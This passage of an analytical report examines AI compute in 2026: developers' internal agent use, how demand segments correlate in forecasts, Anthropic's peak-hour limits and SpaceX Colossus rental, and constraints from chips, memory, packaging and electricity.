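A rough calculation shows how soon growth at this rate would exhaust the supply of chips. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that top researchers were using up to $23,000 of tokens a day. If that is the 90th percentile, the average was at least $3,260 a day, because the top tenth of researchers add at least $2,300 to the average and the next four tenths add at least $960. If OpenAI has a thousand researchers, they would use about $0.8 billion of tokens at list prices over 250 working days. At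 half that price, the compute would cost about $0.4 billion.

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's compute spending triples every year, so its cloud bill of $16.3 billion in 2025 would become about $49 billion in 2026. Researchers' agents would account for slightly less than 1% of the 2026 bill. If their use kept doubling every month, they would need OpenAI's entire budget in about eight months, even with the budget still tripling every year. The supply of new chips could not keep up with that growth, because the computing power of the chips sold worldwide each quarter doubles only every nine months.

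Growth could stop well before then. OpenAI could limit its staff's use of agents, or researchers could run out of useful work to delegate. Agents still fail 75% of complex inference-coding tasks, according to Udinmwen, and OpenAI's researchers complain about the agents' poor judgement. But in a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

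### How the three segments compare

| Segment | Size | Growth | Quality of evidence | What would end the growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | Over a billion weekly ChatGPT users and over 10 million Muse accounts | Limited in users, possibly rapid in compute per user | Good for users, very poor for compute | Flat fees or advertising that don't cover the cost of agents |
| Companies | At least 74% of Anthropic's revenue and 79% of it from usage charges | Anthropic's total revenue up 47% in the third quarter of 2026, after 144% in the second | Good for Anthropic's revenue, weak for spending cuts | Bills that rise faster than the benefits, or a move to cheaper open-weight models |
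| Developers' own agents | $2,400 a day at list prices for OpenAI's median researcher, perhaps 1% of its compute | Doubling about every month until October 2026 | One company's figures, in dollars instead of chip time | A shortage of chips, or limits on staff |

The 1% is the least certain number in the table, because it depends on an assumed number of researchers and leaves out everyone else at OpenAI. Anthropic's staff also use agents heavily, but the company measures this differently. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that Claude was leading 26% of such work by August, compared with less than 1% six months earlier. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt, so the percentage can't be converted into chips or dollars.

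### Do the developers' own agents count as research compute?

Most of what OpenAI's researchers ask agents to do is clearly research, so the compute it uses counts as research compute, unlike the compute used by an agent that drafts contracts for the legal department. Code for experiments and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and the use of agents for technical help and for monitoring training runs has grown considerably since. The boundary is vague even within the research organisation, because OpenAI's "researchers" include managers and support staff.

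Reporting agents separately from experiments is still useful because the two compete for chips. The imaginary developer uses 50 units for research and 5 for its own agents. If it couldn't add chips or take any from customers, three doublings of agent use would raise the 5 units to 40 and leave 15 for experiments and training. A single figure combining research and agents would stay at 55, even though experiments and training had lost 35 units. Whether models then improved faster would depend on how much better the agents made the remaining experiments.

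With 15 units left for experiments and training, the agents would have to make each experiment more than three times as useful just to keep up.

Agents also need monitoring by other models. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, The Rundown AI reports, so 40 units of compute for agents would require about 8 more for monitoring.

If OpenAI limited its agents, it would probably use the chips for other research. In August it restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the compute allocated to reinforcement learning on them fell by 59% in a week. Researchers offset about 85% of that decline by running other models on the idle chips. By those figures, Astra had been using about a quarter of the reinforcement-learning compute that OpenAI analysed, and the total fell by only about 2%.

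## Do the different uses grow and shrink together?

Demand for the different uses of AI compute probably rises and falls together, because the same models, prices, investors and chips affect all of them. But the compute a developer allocates to each use can move in opposite directions, since a chip serving a customer cannot run an experiment at the same time. A forecaster who confuses demand with allocation may expect research compute to grow when it is about to shrink.

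The imaginary developer from earlier sections has 100 units of compute: 50 for research, 45 for customers and 5 for its own agents. Suppose it releases a much better model. Customers now want 90 units, researchers want 100 because the new model makes more experiments worth running, and staff want 10 for their agents. Demand for every use has doubled, but the developer still has 100 units. If it gives customers 70, research and agents have to share the other 30, so research gets less compute than before even though researchers want twice as much.

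If the fleet doubled too, everyone could have the compute they wanted. So the uses compete for chips over weeks and months, while the fleet is fixed, but tend to grow together over years, as the developer adds more.

### Why demand tends to move together

A better model is useful to nearly everyone. One that writes better code attracts companies, gives consumers a more capable assistant and does more of the developer's own work. These effects may come at different times because staff may get a new model before customers do, as OpenAI's researchers probably did with GPT-6 Astra.

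Lower prices also increase use in every segment, including inference for research. Axios' *AI's compute wars* notes that usage has grown faster than costs have fallen, so total spending has kept rising.

Investors pay for whatever revenue doesn't cover, which at a young company includes much of the research and all of the free use. If investors lost confidence, research and free use would both shrink. These links are unusually close at Anthropic. Forlini points out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent chips to Anthropic, have invested in it, buy its models and compete with it. If one of them cut back on AI, Anthropic could lose computing power, capital and revenue in the same year.

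All the uses also depend on the same few kinds of chip. A delay in Nvidia's deliveries would slow both research and serving, and a shortage makes both more expensive. Epoch AI reported in May that GPU-hour prices had risen by about 30% in 2026, and considered Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause. But a shortage also forces developers to choose between uses, so sharing chips can make the uses compete as well as grow together.

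### What pulls the uses apart

Efficiency gains often help one use much more than another. For example, reusing agents' caches saves a great deal of serving compute but no pretraining compute. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers in the first half of 2026, up 135% from a year earlier, while revenue grew 14-fold. A forecast that assumed serving costs would grow in line with revenue would have overestimated them by a factor of six.

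Consumer demand could also level off while other demand keeps growing, since the number of ChatGPT users cannot double many more times. If a shortage pushed everyday users onto smaller models, as Epoch AI expects, consumer compute could fall even if people used AI more.

Competition among the five developers affects each one's demand for compute much more than the group's total. In April 2026 Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to data from the corporate-card company Ramp cited by Axios. By the summer OpenAI was gaining ground again. When a customer switches between the two, both companies' need for chips changes but the total hardly does. The whole group loses customers who switch to open-weight models, so as those models get cheaper, all five developers become more likely to lose business at once.

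### The effect on a forecast

The correlation between segments of demand determines how much the errors in their forecasts cancel out in the total. Suppose a forecaster divides demand into n segments of equal size. Each segment's forecast has the same uncertainty s, which is the standard deviation of the error as a fraction of the segment's size. The errors of any two segments have a correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

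Each segment is 1/n of the total, so its error adds (s/n)² to the variance of the total. There are n of these terms. Each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of segments adds r(s/n)². Adding everything up and taking the square root gives

uncertainty of the total = s × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r)

With five segments and an uncertainty of 0.5 for each, the results are:

| Correlation between segments | Uncertainty of the total | Chance that demand is less than half the forecast |
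|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 1% |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 8% |
| 0.8 | 0.46 | 14% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 16% |

The last column also assumes that errors follow a normal distribution. The chance of a very bad year is about 1 in 80 if the segments are independent, and about 1 in 7 if they have a correlation of 0.8.

Splitting the forecast into more segments does little to reduce its uncertainty when the segments are highly correlated. With the correlation still at 0.8, going from five segments to 50 lowers the uncertainty only from 0.46 to 0.45. A very detailed forecast can therefore look much more reliable than it is.

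Real segments differ in size, which affects the uncertainty mainly when the segments are independent. With the imaginary developer's proportions (50 for research, 25 for companies, 20 for consumers and 5 for its own agents), the uncertainty is 0.30 with no correlation and 0.47 with a correlation of 0.8. The segments also must not overlap. "Agents" and "enterprise" share much of the same compute, so their errors are correlated by definition.

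Another assumption is that demand is as likely to exceed the forecast by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount. This is reasonable for a mature business but doubtful for a frontier developer, whose demand can be several times the forecast but can't fall below zero. During a shortage, though, demand above the forecast has little effect on the total compute in use, because the developer can't serve more demand than its fleet can handle. Correlation then matters mainly because demand could fall short in several segments at once.

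The formula also shows why the correlation between uses of a full fleet is weak evidence about demand. If the total is fixed, its uncertainty is zero, which requires an average correlation of −0.25 between five equal uses, or exactly −1 between two. If research and serving were the only uses of a full fleet of fixed size, one would always fall when the other rose, even if demand for both was growing at the same rate.

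### Research and serving at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's recent history looks like competition between uses by one measure and joint growth by another. Research took a smaller share of its compute spending in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests that serving customers was crowding research out. But spending on research still grew, because its total compute was growing so fast.

At Anthropic, by contrast, compute spending on everything other than serving grew about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while spending on serving grew 2.4 times. Subtracting Kahn's figures for serving from the company's compute bills leaves about $1.3 billion in the first period and $6.5 billion in the second, most of it for research.

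These comparisons are rough, but the difference between the companies is large. Customer demand grew very quickly at both, but serving customers took a growing share of compute at one and a shrinking share at the other. The split depends not only on demand but also on how efficiently a developer can serve its customers and how much compute its managers set aside for research.

### Anthropic's surge and the peak-hour limits

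Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Parekh, in *AI*, quotes a New York Times report in which Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth that year and was on course for 80-fold. Anthropic had ordered its chips based on the tenfold plan.

Anthropic first tried to move demand to quieter times. From 13 to 28 March, it offered users double their usual five-hour allowance outside weekday peak hours (Anthropic, 2026). Peak hours were 8 am to 2 pm in New York, when European offices are also open, so the peak probably came mainly from people at work. The offer excluded business customers on Enterprise plans.

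Before the promotion ended, Anthropic acknowledged that it was also restricting use at peak times. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that sessions on the free, Pro and Max plans used up their five-hour allowance faster during peak hours, while weekly limits stayed the same. About 7% of users would hit limits they had not hit before. Pro subscribers were affected most, while only about 2% of people on the most expensive Max plan would notice.

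The burden therefore fell mostly on people who pay nothing or a flat fee, and less on customers who pay for what they use. Research seems to have kept its share, since it used most of Anthropic's compute in that half-year. This fits its finance chief's statement that compute for model development has a minimum level. The competition for chips was mostly between groups of customers.

Anthropic could also reduce the competition by running more research outside peak hours. It already schedules training around them, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by Axios. Peak hours are 30 of the 168 hours in a week. If the imaginary developer's customers need 45 units at peak times and 30 at others, research can have 15 extra units for the remaining 138 hours. This raises its average from 50 units to about 62 without new chips. A large training run may be difficult to expand and shrink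 every day, but small experiments and synthetic data generation are easier to move.

OpenAI responded to Anthropic's limits by saying it would double its own. Anthropic's shortage thus gave OpenAI a chance to win its customers. According to Axios, Amodei has indicated that he would rather lose some customers for a while than buy too much compute, because there is "no hedge on earth" against overbuying.

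### The rental of Colossus

Anthropic soon got more chips by renting Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX, a competitor, in May 2026. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's prospectus, which gives the price as $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee for the first two months. Either company could end the agreements with 90 days' notice.

This compute was expensive. Colossus 1 provides about 280,000 H100e, so the rent would have been $6.10 per H100e-hour if Anthropic had received nothing else. If its part of Colossus 2 was as large as Colossus 1, the price was about $3. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic was paying $1.95 at the end of 2024.

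Anthropic raised usage limits for some users of its coding agent when it announced the deal. The software vendor Verdent (2026) reports that in May Anthropic also removed the peak-hour penalty for Pro and Max subscribers and raised weekly limits by half until 13 July. The restrictions on those subscribers had lasted about two months.

SpaceX may have rented out Colossus 1 because the site was hard to use, even though it still wanted compute, rather than because demand for its own model, Grok, was weak. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of communication delays and mismatched chips. Parekh mentions a report that Colossus 1 ran at 11% utilisation while training Grok, compared with more than 40% at other developers. That figure appears to measure how close chips come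 to their peak speed, so it does not mean that 89% of them were idle.

The short lease is also evidence that SpaceX expected to want the site back. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, quotes Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, as saying in May that SpaceX asked for the short term. A landlord with no use for a building would normally want a long lease.

Since then SpaceX has rented out more computing power. By October, two agreements with Anthropic covered up to $120.5 billion of it through 2029. Anthropic expects to receive the last of the capacity in December 2026, when the rent will reach about $3.1 billion a month, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026). But SpaceX kept much of the expanded Colossus 2 for its own laboratory.

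The Colossus deal moved chips from one frontier developer to another. Even without Colossus 2, it added about a quarter to Anthropic's end-of-2025 fleet, but it left the combined fleet of the five developers unchanged. Forecasts for a single developer are therefore less certain than forecasts for the group.

The rental also made the two companies more likely to grow and shrink together. In the third quarter of 2026, SpaceX earned $5.03 billion, 34.5% of its revenue, from a single unnamed customer that Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. SpaceX pays for its own laboratory from the same accounts. If Anthropic lost its customers and gave up the lease, SpaceX would get its chips back but would have much less money to buy new ones.

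### When customers leave

A fall in customer demand first helps research, then hurts it several months later. The developer has already bought or rented its chips, so researchers can immediately use those that customers no longer need, at almost no extra cost. But the lost revenue leaves less money for the next fleet of chips.

Suppose the imaginary developer had planned to triple its fleet to 300 units next year and give 150 of them to research. Then customers cut their use from 45 units to 25. If research takes the 20 spare units, it grows from 50 to 70 this year, a gain of 40%. But the developer can now afford only 150 units next year. If customers take 45 of these and the staff's agents take 5, research gets 100, a third less than planned. These figures are invented, and the size of next year's loss depends on how much the developer can borrow or raise from investors.

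Under its contracts, Anthropic could lose customer demand before it can reduce its compute. Kahn notes that many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic owes much of its compute spending regardless. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates in *Anthropic, Amended* that Anthropic could leave one of its SpaceX rental agreements in early April 2027 at the earliest and the other at the end of May. If customers had cut back sharply at the start of December 2026, research could have used the spare SpaceX chips for four to six months.

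After that, the fleet could shrink quickly. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, including $5.0 billion on short-term compute, which costs much more than its long-term capacity. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to give up the SpaceX chips first, and Anthropic has said it wants to replace short-term compute with its own long-term capacity. A drop in demand would probably lead it to give up short-term compute sooner. But Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, so it could keep its chips through a bad year if it believed that customers would return.

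No frontier developer has yet reported a large fall in customer demand, so the evidence for this sequence is indirect. The closest case is Anthropic's third quarter of 2026, when revenue growth slowed to 47% but compute spending rose 77%. If serving costs were about 27% of compute spending in the second quarter, as Kahn's figures suggest for the half-year, and then grew as fast as revenue, spending on everything else rose by nearly 90%. One would expect this if slower growth in customer demand had left more chips for research. But Anthropic had agreed to rent many of those chips months before growth slowed, and part of the increase came from higher prices for short-term compute, not extra capacity.

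Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to short-term compute and to $2.0 billion of accounting charges for matching donations.

A surge in demand first leaves a developer short of chips, then brings in money to buy more. Anthropic's surge caused a shortage in March, and by May the company was spending its new revenue on a larger fleet. If customers move from one developer to another, the developer that loses them has more chips for research for a few months, while its rival has to choose between serving the new customers and running experiments. Over the following year the advantage reverses, because the rival has more money for chips.

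### What would measure the correlation

Public data aren't enough to calculate the correlation between growth in the different uses. The longest series for any developer is OpenAI's power capacity at the end of three years, which gives two growth rates. OpenAI's split between research and serving is available for only two years, so each use has one growth rate. Even two growth rates per use wouldn't help, because a line always passes through two points and the correlation would be 1 or −1.

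The 0.8 in the example is therefore a judgement. The shared causes of growth make a correlation of zero hard to believe, and differences such as the one between OpenAI and Anthropic make a correlation of 1 unlikely.

A useful dataset would give chip-hours for each use, every month or quarter, for several developers. It would also need some record of unmet demand, such as refused requests or tightened limits. Without this, the uses would look negatively correlated when the fleet was full, whatever was happening to demand, because chips given to one use are unavailable to the others. The developers' forecasts would also help, because the formula depends on forecast errors. Every use of AI has grown in recent years, so their totals would be highly correlated even if the forecast errors for each use were unrelated.

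Measuring the correlation precisely would take a fairly long series. If 12 quarters of data gave a correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval would run from about 0.4 to 0.94. With 36 months of data it would run from about 0.64 to 0.89, or wider if one month's surprise tended to carry over into the next. But a forecaster doesn't need much precision. In the example with five segments, a correlation of 0.4 gives an uncertainty of 0.36 for the total and a correlation of 0.94 gives 0.49, both well above the 0.22 that comes from assuming the segments are independent.

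Some of this information may soon become public if Anthropic completes its listing, because it will then have to report its results every quarter. Those reports should show the cost of serving customers alongside the rest of its compute bill. But three years of reports would cover only one company, only in dollars, and would show little about a downturn unless one occurred in that time.

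## How fast can chips, data centres and electricity be added?

The computing power that chip makers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At the end of 2025 the tightest limits on production were probably memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory to processors. Electricity takes longer to add, and a shortage would leave finished chips idle.

### Chip sales

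Quarterly sales of AI chips, measured in H100 equivalents, are doubling about every nine months, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. They grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Some evidence points to a further slowdown since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find it statistically significant. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026, so a slowdown may only be a lull between chip generations.

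The total sold to date is growing slightly faster than quarterly sales. It roughly tripled in 2025 to 20 million H100e, about 13 million of which were sold that year. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, makers will sell another 33 million and the total will reach 53 million, 2.7 times the 2025 total. This is close to the 2.6-fold annual growth that Li found. An older Epoch AI estimate of 3.3-fold a year starts in 2022 and includes the 2023 surge, so it overstates current growth.

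You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. Newer models made up more of the shipments, so total computing power rose faster, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents (H100e). If world sales of AI chips followed the trend, they came to about 8 million H100e that quarter, and TPUs made up about 25% of them.

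Broadcom expects much slower growth than a doubling every quarter, which would be 16-fold in a year. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* gives the company's AI chip revenue as $16.7 billion for its third fiscal quarter, with a forecast of $21.7 billion for the fourth, a rise of 30%. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the AI business might double next year. If it did, and a dollar bought 30% more computing power, Broadcom's compute shipments would grow 2.6-fold, about as fast as world sales of computing power are growing now.

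These figures are estimates, and some of them have changed a lot. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million in March 2026, after Amazon disclosed its volumes. This removed about 740,000 H100e, a large change for Amazon but only about 4% of the world total. In January, Epoch AI had raised its estimate of TPU computing power by 36%, mostly because it concluded that Google had moved to newer models sooner than it had assumed.

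Epoch AI checks its chip estimates by comparing the packaging and memory those chips would have needed with what suppliers produced. If the chips would have needed more than suppliers produced, the estimates are too high. Epoch AI's *FAQ* puts the probability of such a shortfall in 2025 at about zero for packaging and 5% for memory.

### From sale to operation

The delay between a chip's sale and its operation is harder to estimate. CoreWeave measured its figures of three months, and later a few weeks, from when it received the hardware. But Nvidia may record a sale earlier, when it ships chips to a server manufacturer, so the delay can be longer than the installation time.

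A constant delay between selling chips and putting them to use lowers the number of working chips without changing their growth rate for long, but a lengthening delay slows growth. If the total number of chips sold grows 2.7-fold in a year while the delay rises from one quarter to two, the number of working chips grows only 2.1-fold. This could happen if chip factories expanded faster than data centres or power supplies, and sales figures would not show it.

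### More spending and cheaper computing power

Growth in computing power equals growth in spending multiplied by growth in compute per dollar. Epoch AI reports that hyperscalers' capex has been growing about 70% a year, and that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective a year. Together, these rates imply that computing power grows about 2.2 times a year, less than the observed 2.5 times. At the same growth in spending, compute per dollar would have to improve by about 47% a year to account for the observed rate.

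The 30% is close to Epoch AI's long-run figure for hardware, which has performance per dollar doubling every 2.5 years, or growing 32% a year. But Epoch AI's figure measures improvement from one chip generation to the next. The average dollar can also buy more computing power for other reasons, the most important probably being a change in which chips companies buy. The table uses average prices and ratings from Epoch AI's sales data.

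| Chip | H100e per chip | Price per chip | Price per H100e | Rated watts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | $12,000 | $38,100 | 1,270 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 700 |
| AMD MI300X | 1.32 | $12,500 | $9,500 | 570 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.67 | $4,000 | $5,900 | 740 |
| Google TPU v6e | 0.93 | $4,100 | $4,400 | 410 |

One H100-equivalent of compute (H100e) costs nearly six times as much when bought as an Nvidia H100 as it costs Google as a v6e TPU. If a buyer moved a tenth of its budget from H100s to TPUs at these prices, its compute per dollar would rise by 47%, even if no chip had improved. The comparison favours the TPU, because its price is what Google pays its suppliers, while the H100's includes Nvidia's profit. Epoch AI plans to change the TPU prices it uses now that Google also sells the chips to customers such as Anthropic.

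Timing also explains some of the gap. The 2.5-fold growth rate covers the period since early 2024, when spending was rising faster than 70% a year. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives Nvidia's revenue from computing products as $38.9 billion in the year to January 2024 and $102.3 billion in the following year, a rise of 163%.

Compute per dollar also improves in jumps. In Epoch AI's data for Nvidia and Google chips, the average price per H100e barely fell, from about $25,200 in the third quarter of 2023 to $24,800 a year later. The H100 dominated sales in both periods, and Nvidia's weaker H20, designed for the Chinese market, raised the later average.

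Number formats have a large effect on comparisons over longer periods. The H100 performs 17 times as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, an improvement of 60% a year, because newer chips can work with less precise numbers. Epoch AI thinks most of the easy gains from lower precision had been used up by 2025.

Once the mix of chips stops changing, 30% a year is a safer assumption than 47% for growth in computing power per dollar. The choice matters more in longer forecasts. If spending grows 70% a year, yearly sales of computing power would rise about 11-fold in three years at 30% and about 16-fold at 47%.

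### Capital expenditure

The five hyperscalers, including Oracle, spent $140.6 billion on capex in the last quarter of 2025 and $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Stewart reports that they are on course to spend $770 billion in 2026, which implies about $450 billion for 2025 at the 70% growth rate. Spending would have to rise by about 14% a quarter for the rest of 2026 to reach that total.

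Stewart's figure of over $1 trillion for 2027 comes from extending the trend, not from adding up company plans. Another year of 70% growth would bring the total to $1.3 trillion. Epoch AI warns that rapid growth after 2026 is not guaranteed, since capex already takes up most of these companies' operating profits.

In July, Alphabet raised its planned spending for 2026 from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion, according to GSFM's *AI Data Center Compute Capacity, U.S. Versus The Rest Of The World* (2026). GSFM, a fund manager, also notes that Google Cloud's order backlog nearly quadrupled in a year, which suggests customers wanted more computing power than Google could supply.

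Capex can be compared with chip sales by converting it into gigawatts of data centre capacity. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. At that price, the five companies' $770 billion of capex would pay for about 20 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that these companies own about 71% of the world's AI compute. If other owners spent in proportion to their share, capex worldwide would pay for about 28 gigawatts.

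Chip sales give a similar answer. If makers sell 33 million H100e in 2026 and a gigawatt runs 1.2 million H100e of Blackwell chips, the new chips need about 28 gigawatts. The data are too rough to expect such a close match. Some capex pays for warehouses and ordinary servers, which lowers the spending estimate, while Google and Amazon get more computing power for their money by using their own chips. But because the two estimates agree, neither can be far off unless both methods are badly wrong in the same direction.

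### Memory and packaging

An AI chip needs a processor, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and packaging that connects them closely enough for data to move quickly. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of its main type of advanced packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced processor manufacturing.

These shares show why memory and packaging are the nearest limits. AI companies can get more processors by outbidding phone and computer makers for factory capacity, but they already buy nearly all high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, so supply of those can grow only as fast as suppliers expand.

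Epoch AI calls memory "perhaps the most binding constraint" on chip production in late 2025. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. A Micron executive described the shortage that December as the worst gap between supply and demand in 25 years in the industry. By May 2026 memory made up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024.

New chips also have more memory for the same amount of arithmetic. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, while a GB300 has 288 gigabytes for about 2.5 H100e, or 115 gigabytes per H100e, which is 44% more than the H100. Memory production therefore has to grow faster than computing power during a change of generation like this one. Chip makers could reverse this by putting less memory on each chip, but those chips would run AI agents poorly.

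Doubling packaging capacity, measured in wafers, also doesn't necessarily double the number of chips, because newer packages can be much larger. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports that Broadcom's newest packages can exceed 6,000 square millimetres, compared with about 2,500 for conventional designs. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, enough for at most 28 of the smaller packages or 11 of the larger ones. Each larger package does much more computation, though, because it can also hold processors stacked on top of each other.

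### Chip factories

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all leading AI chips, whichever company designs them, and most of its factories are in Taiwan. The exception is Huawei, which lost access to TSMC because of US export controls and accounted for about 6% of AI chips in 2025. TSMC's factories depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the smallest features on a chip. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes these machines.

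Factory capacity should become a limit later than memory because AI still uses little of it. If AI's use of advanced processor manufacturing doubled every year from 12%, it would reach 96% in three years, but other buyers would resist well before then. TSMC is also expanding, with new factories under construction in Arizona, Japan and Germany. These take years to start production, so most of the extra processors in the next year or two will have to come from existing factories.

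A disaster in Taiwan would change this order immediately. The 12% share is no protection against losing the factories themselves.

### Data centres and electricity

Companies can now take the largest data centres from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing power has doubled every seven months since August 2024. These rates imply that computing power per watt at the largest sites rose by about 40% a year, though the two records may belong to different sites.

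Some capacity arrives sooner. In April 2026 Anthropic signed an expanded agreement with Amazon that aimed to bring one gigawatt of Trainium chips online by the end of the year. That schedule is possible only if Amazon had already secured the land and power, so it is a poor guide to how long a new site takes.

More efficient chips have not reduced the need for electricity, because compute per dollar has improved about as fast as compute per watt. Each dollar spent on AI chips still buys hardware that draws about as many watts as before, so if spending on chips grows 70% a year, the power that new chips need also grows about 70% a year. Epoch AI says that leading chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, but also that their efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, which is only 29% a year. The lower rate better fits its example of the B200 of 2024, which does about three times as much computation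 per watt as the A100 of 2020, or 32% more a year.

Chip components are likely to limit growth before grid connections and power stations do, but shortages of grid connections and power stations last longer. A site needs a high-voltage connection, and the grid behind it may need new lines or generators. A company can avoid part of the wait by installing its own gas turbines, but it then competes with utilities for them. Much of this depends on the United States, where 72% of the computing power shipped since 2022 has ended up, according to Stewart. GSFM's claim that the country has 93% of the world's AI compute is hard to reconcile with that figure.

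#### From gigawatts to H100e

CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom and two finance companies, Apollo and Blackstone, intend to provide over 20 gigawatts of computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028.

1. Suppose the 20 gigawatts cover whole sites. Computing equipment then gets less, by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7, which leaves 12 to 18 gigawatts.
2. The Nvidia chips and TPUs that Anthropic used in 2025 provided about 980,000 H100e per gigawatt. At that rate, 12 to 18 gigawatts would run 12 to 18 million H100e.
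3. Later chips will be more efficient. If computing power per watt improves 30% a year for two and a half years, the result is roughly 22 to 34 million H100e.

Chip makers worldwide had sold only 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. The plan is a target, and most of its capacity does not exist yet. Only the first gigawatt, for Anthropic, was under way in mid-2026, with $35 billion of financing.

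#### Checking chip counts against power

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that this much compute needs over 10 gigawatts. That is about 670 watts per H100 equivalent, close to Nvidia's 700-watt rating for the H100, so the figure must cover the chips alone. Doubling it to allow for servers and cooling gives over 20 gigawatts, which fits Epoch AI's statement that AI data centres had reached tens of gigawatts by late 2025, about the peak demand of New York State. But the agreement is weak evidence, because Epoch AI derived the 10 gigawatts from its chip counts.

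Satellite images and construction permits are better evidence because they do not depend on sales data. Epoch AI estimates that Project Rainier's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and 700,000 H100e. Trainium2 provides 754,000 H100e per gigawatt, so the chips and their computing equipment would need about 0.93 gigawatts. That leaves 16% of the site's power for cooling and other uses, which is reasonable if the 1.1 gigawatts describe the whole site. Epoch AI's site database covers about 44% of the world's AI compute, so more than half has not been checked this way.

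National electricity statistics provide another rough check on the chip counts. They usually measure energy used over a year, and a gigawatt running continuously uses 8.76 terawatt-hours in that time. If 16 million H100e needed 20 gigawatts and averaged 70% of that over the year, they would use about 120 terawatt-hours. An energy agency's figure for all data centres would have to be higher, since it also includes web hosting, storage and ordinary business software. A lower figure would mean that the chip counts were too high or that many chips stood idle.

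#### What electricity data cannot show

Electricity meter readings don't show whether power was used for a training run or a user's chat. At a site that rents to several customers, they don't even show how much each customer uses.

A constant power load over the day is compatible with almost any split between research and serving. Customers are busiest in working hours, while a large training run draws power steadily, but developers even out the load by running research in the quiet hours. Anthropic, for example, schedules training around peak times.

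Planned capacity is even less informative. A company may request power from several utilities for one project and build in only one place, so adding up the requests would overstate future demand. The total also would not show which developer would use each site.

### Rental prices as a sign of scarcity

The price of renting chips shows more directly than any count of chips whether supply is keeping up with demand. Compute per dollar is improving by 30% a year, so rents should fall by about 23% a year if nothing else changes. Instead, they rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026, and by May they were about 45% above where falling hardware costs alone would have put them.

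A one-gigawatt data centre that costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run would cost about $8.5 billion a year if the owner spread the building cost over five years. If it ran a million H100e around the clock, that would be about $1 per H100e-hour, before interest and profit. The $1.20 to $1.50 per H100e-hour that Epoch AI assumes Meta paid in 2025 would have left the owners a normal-looking margin over that cost.

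Later deals were far more expensive, at perhaps $4.50 for Google's rental from SpaceX and $3 to $6.10 for Anthropic's. These prices are not a market average, and the customers probably paid extra to get chips soon and be able to return them early. But they would hardly have paid several times the cost of building a data centre if they could have got the same chips elsewhere at short notice, so computing power was probably still scarce in the autumn.

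High rents most affect developers that ordered too little capacity in advance, because they have to buy the rest at short-term prices. Developers that signed multi-year contracts before the shortage, as OpenAI mostly did, keep paying the agreed prices for that capacity. Short-term prices are so high that the short-term half of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 probably bought much less than half of its computing power.

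## Who pays for the computing power, and what if one source of revenue stalls?

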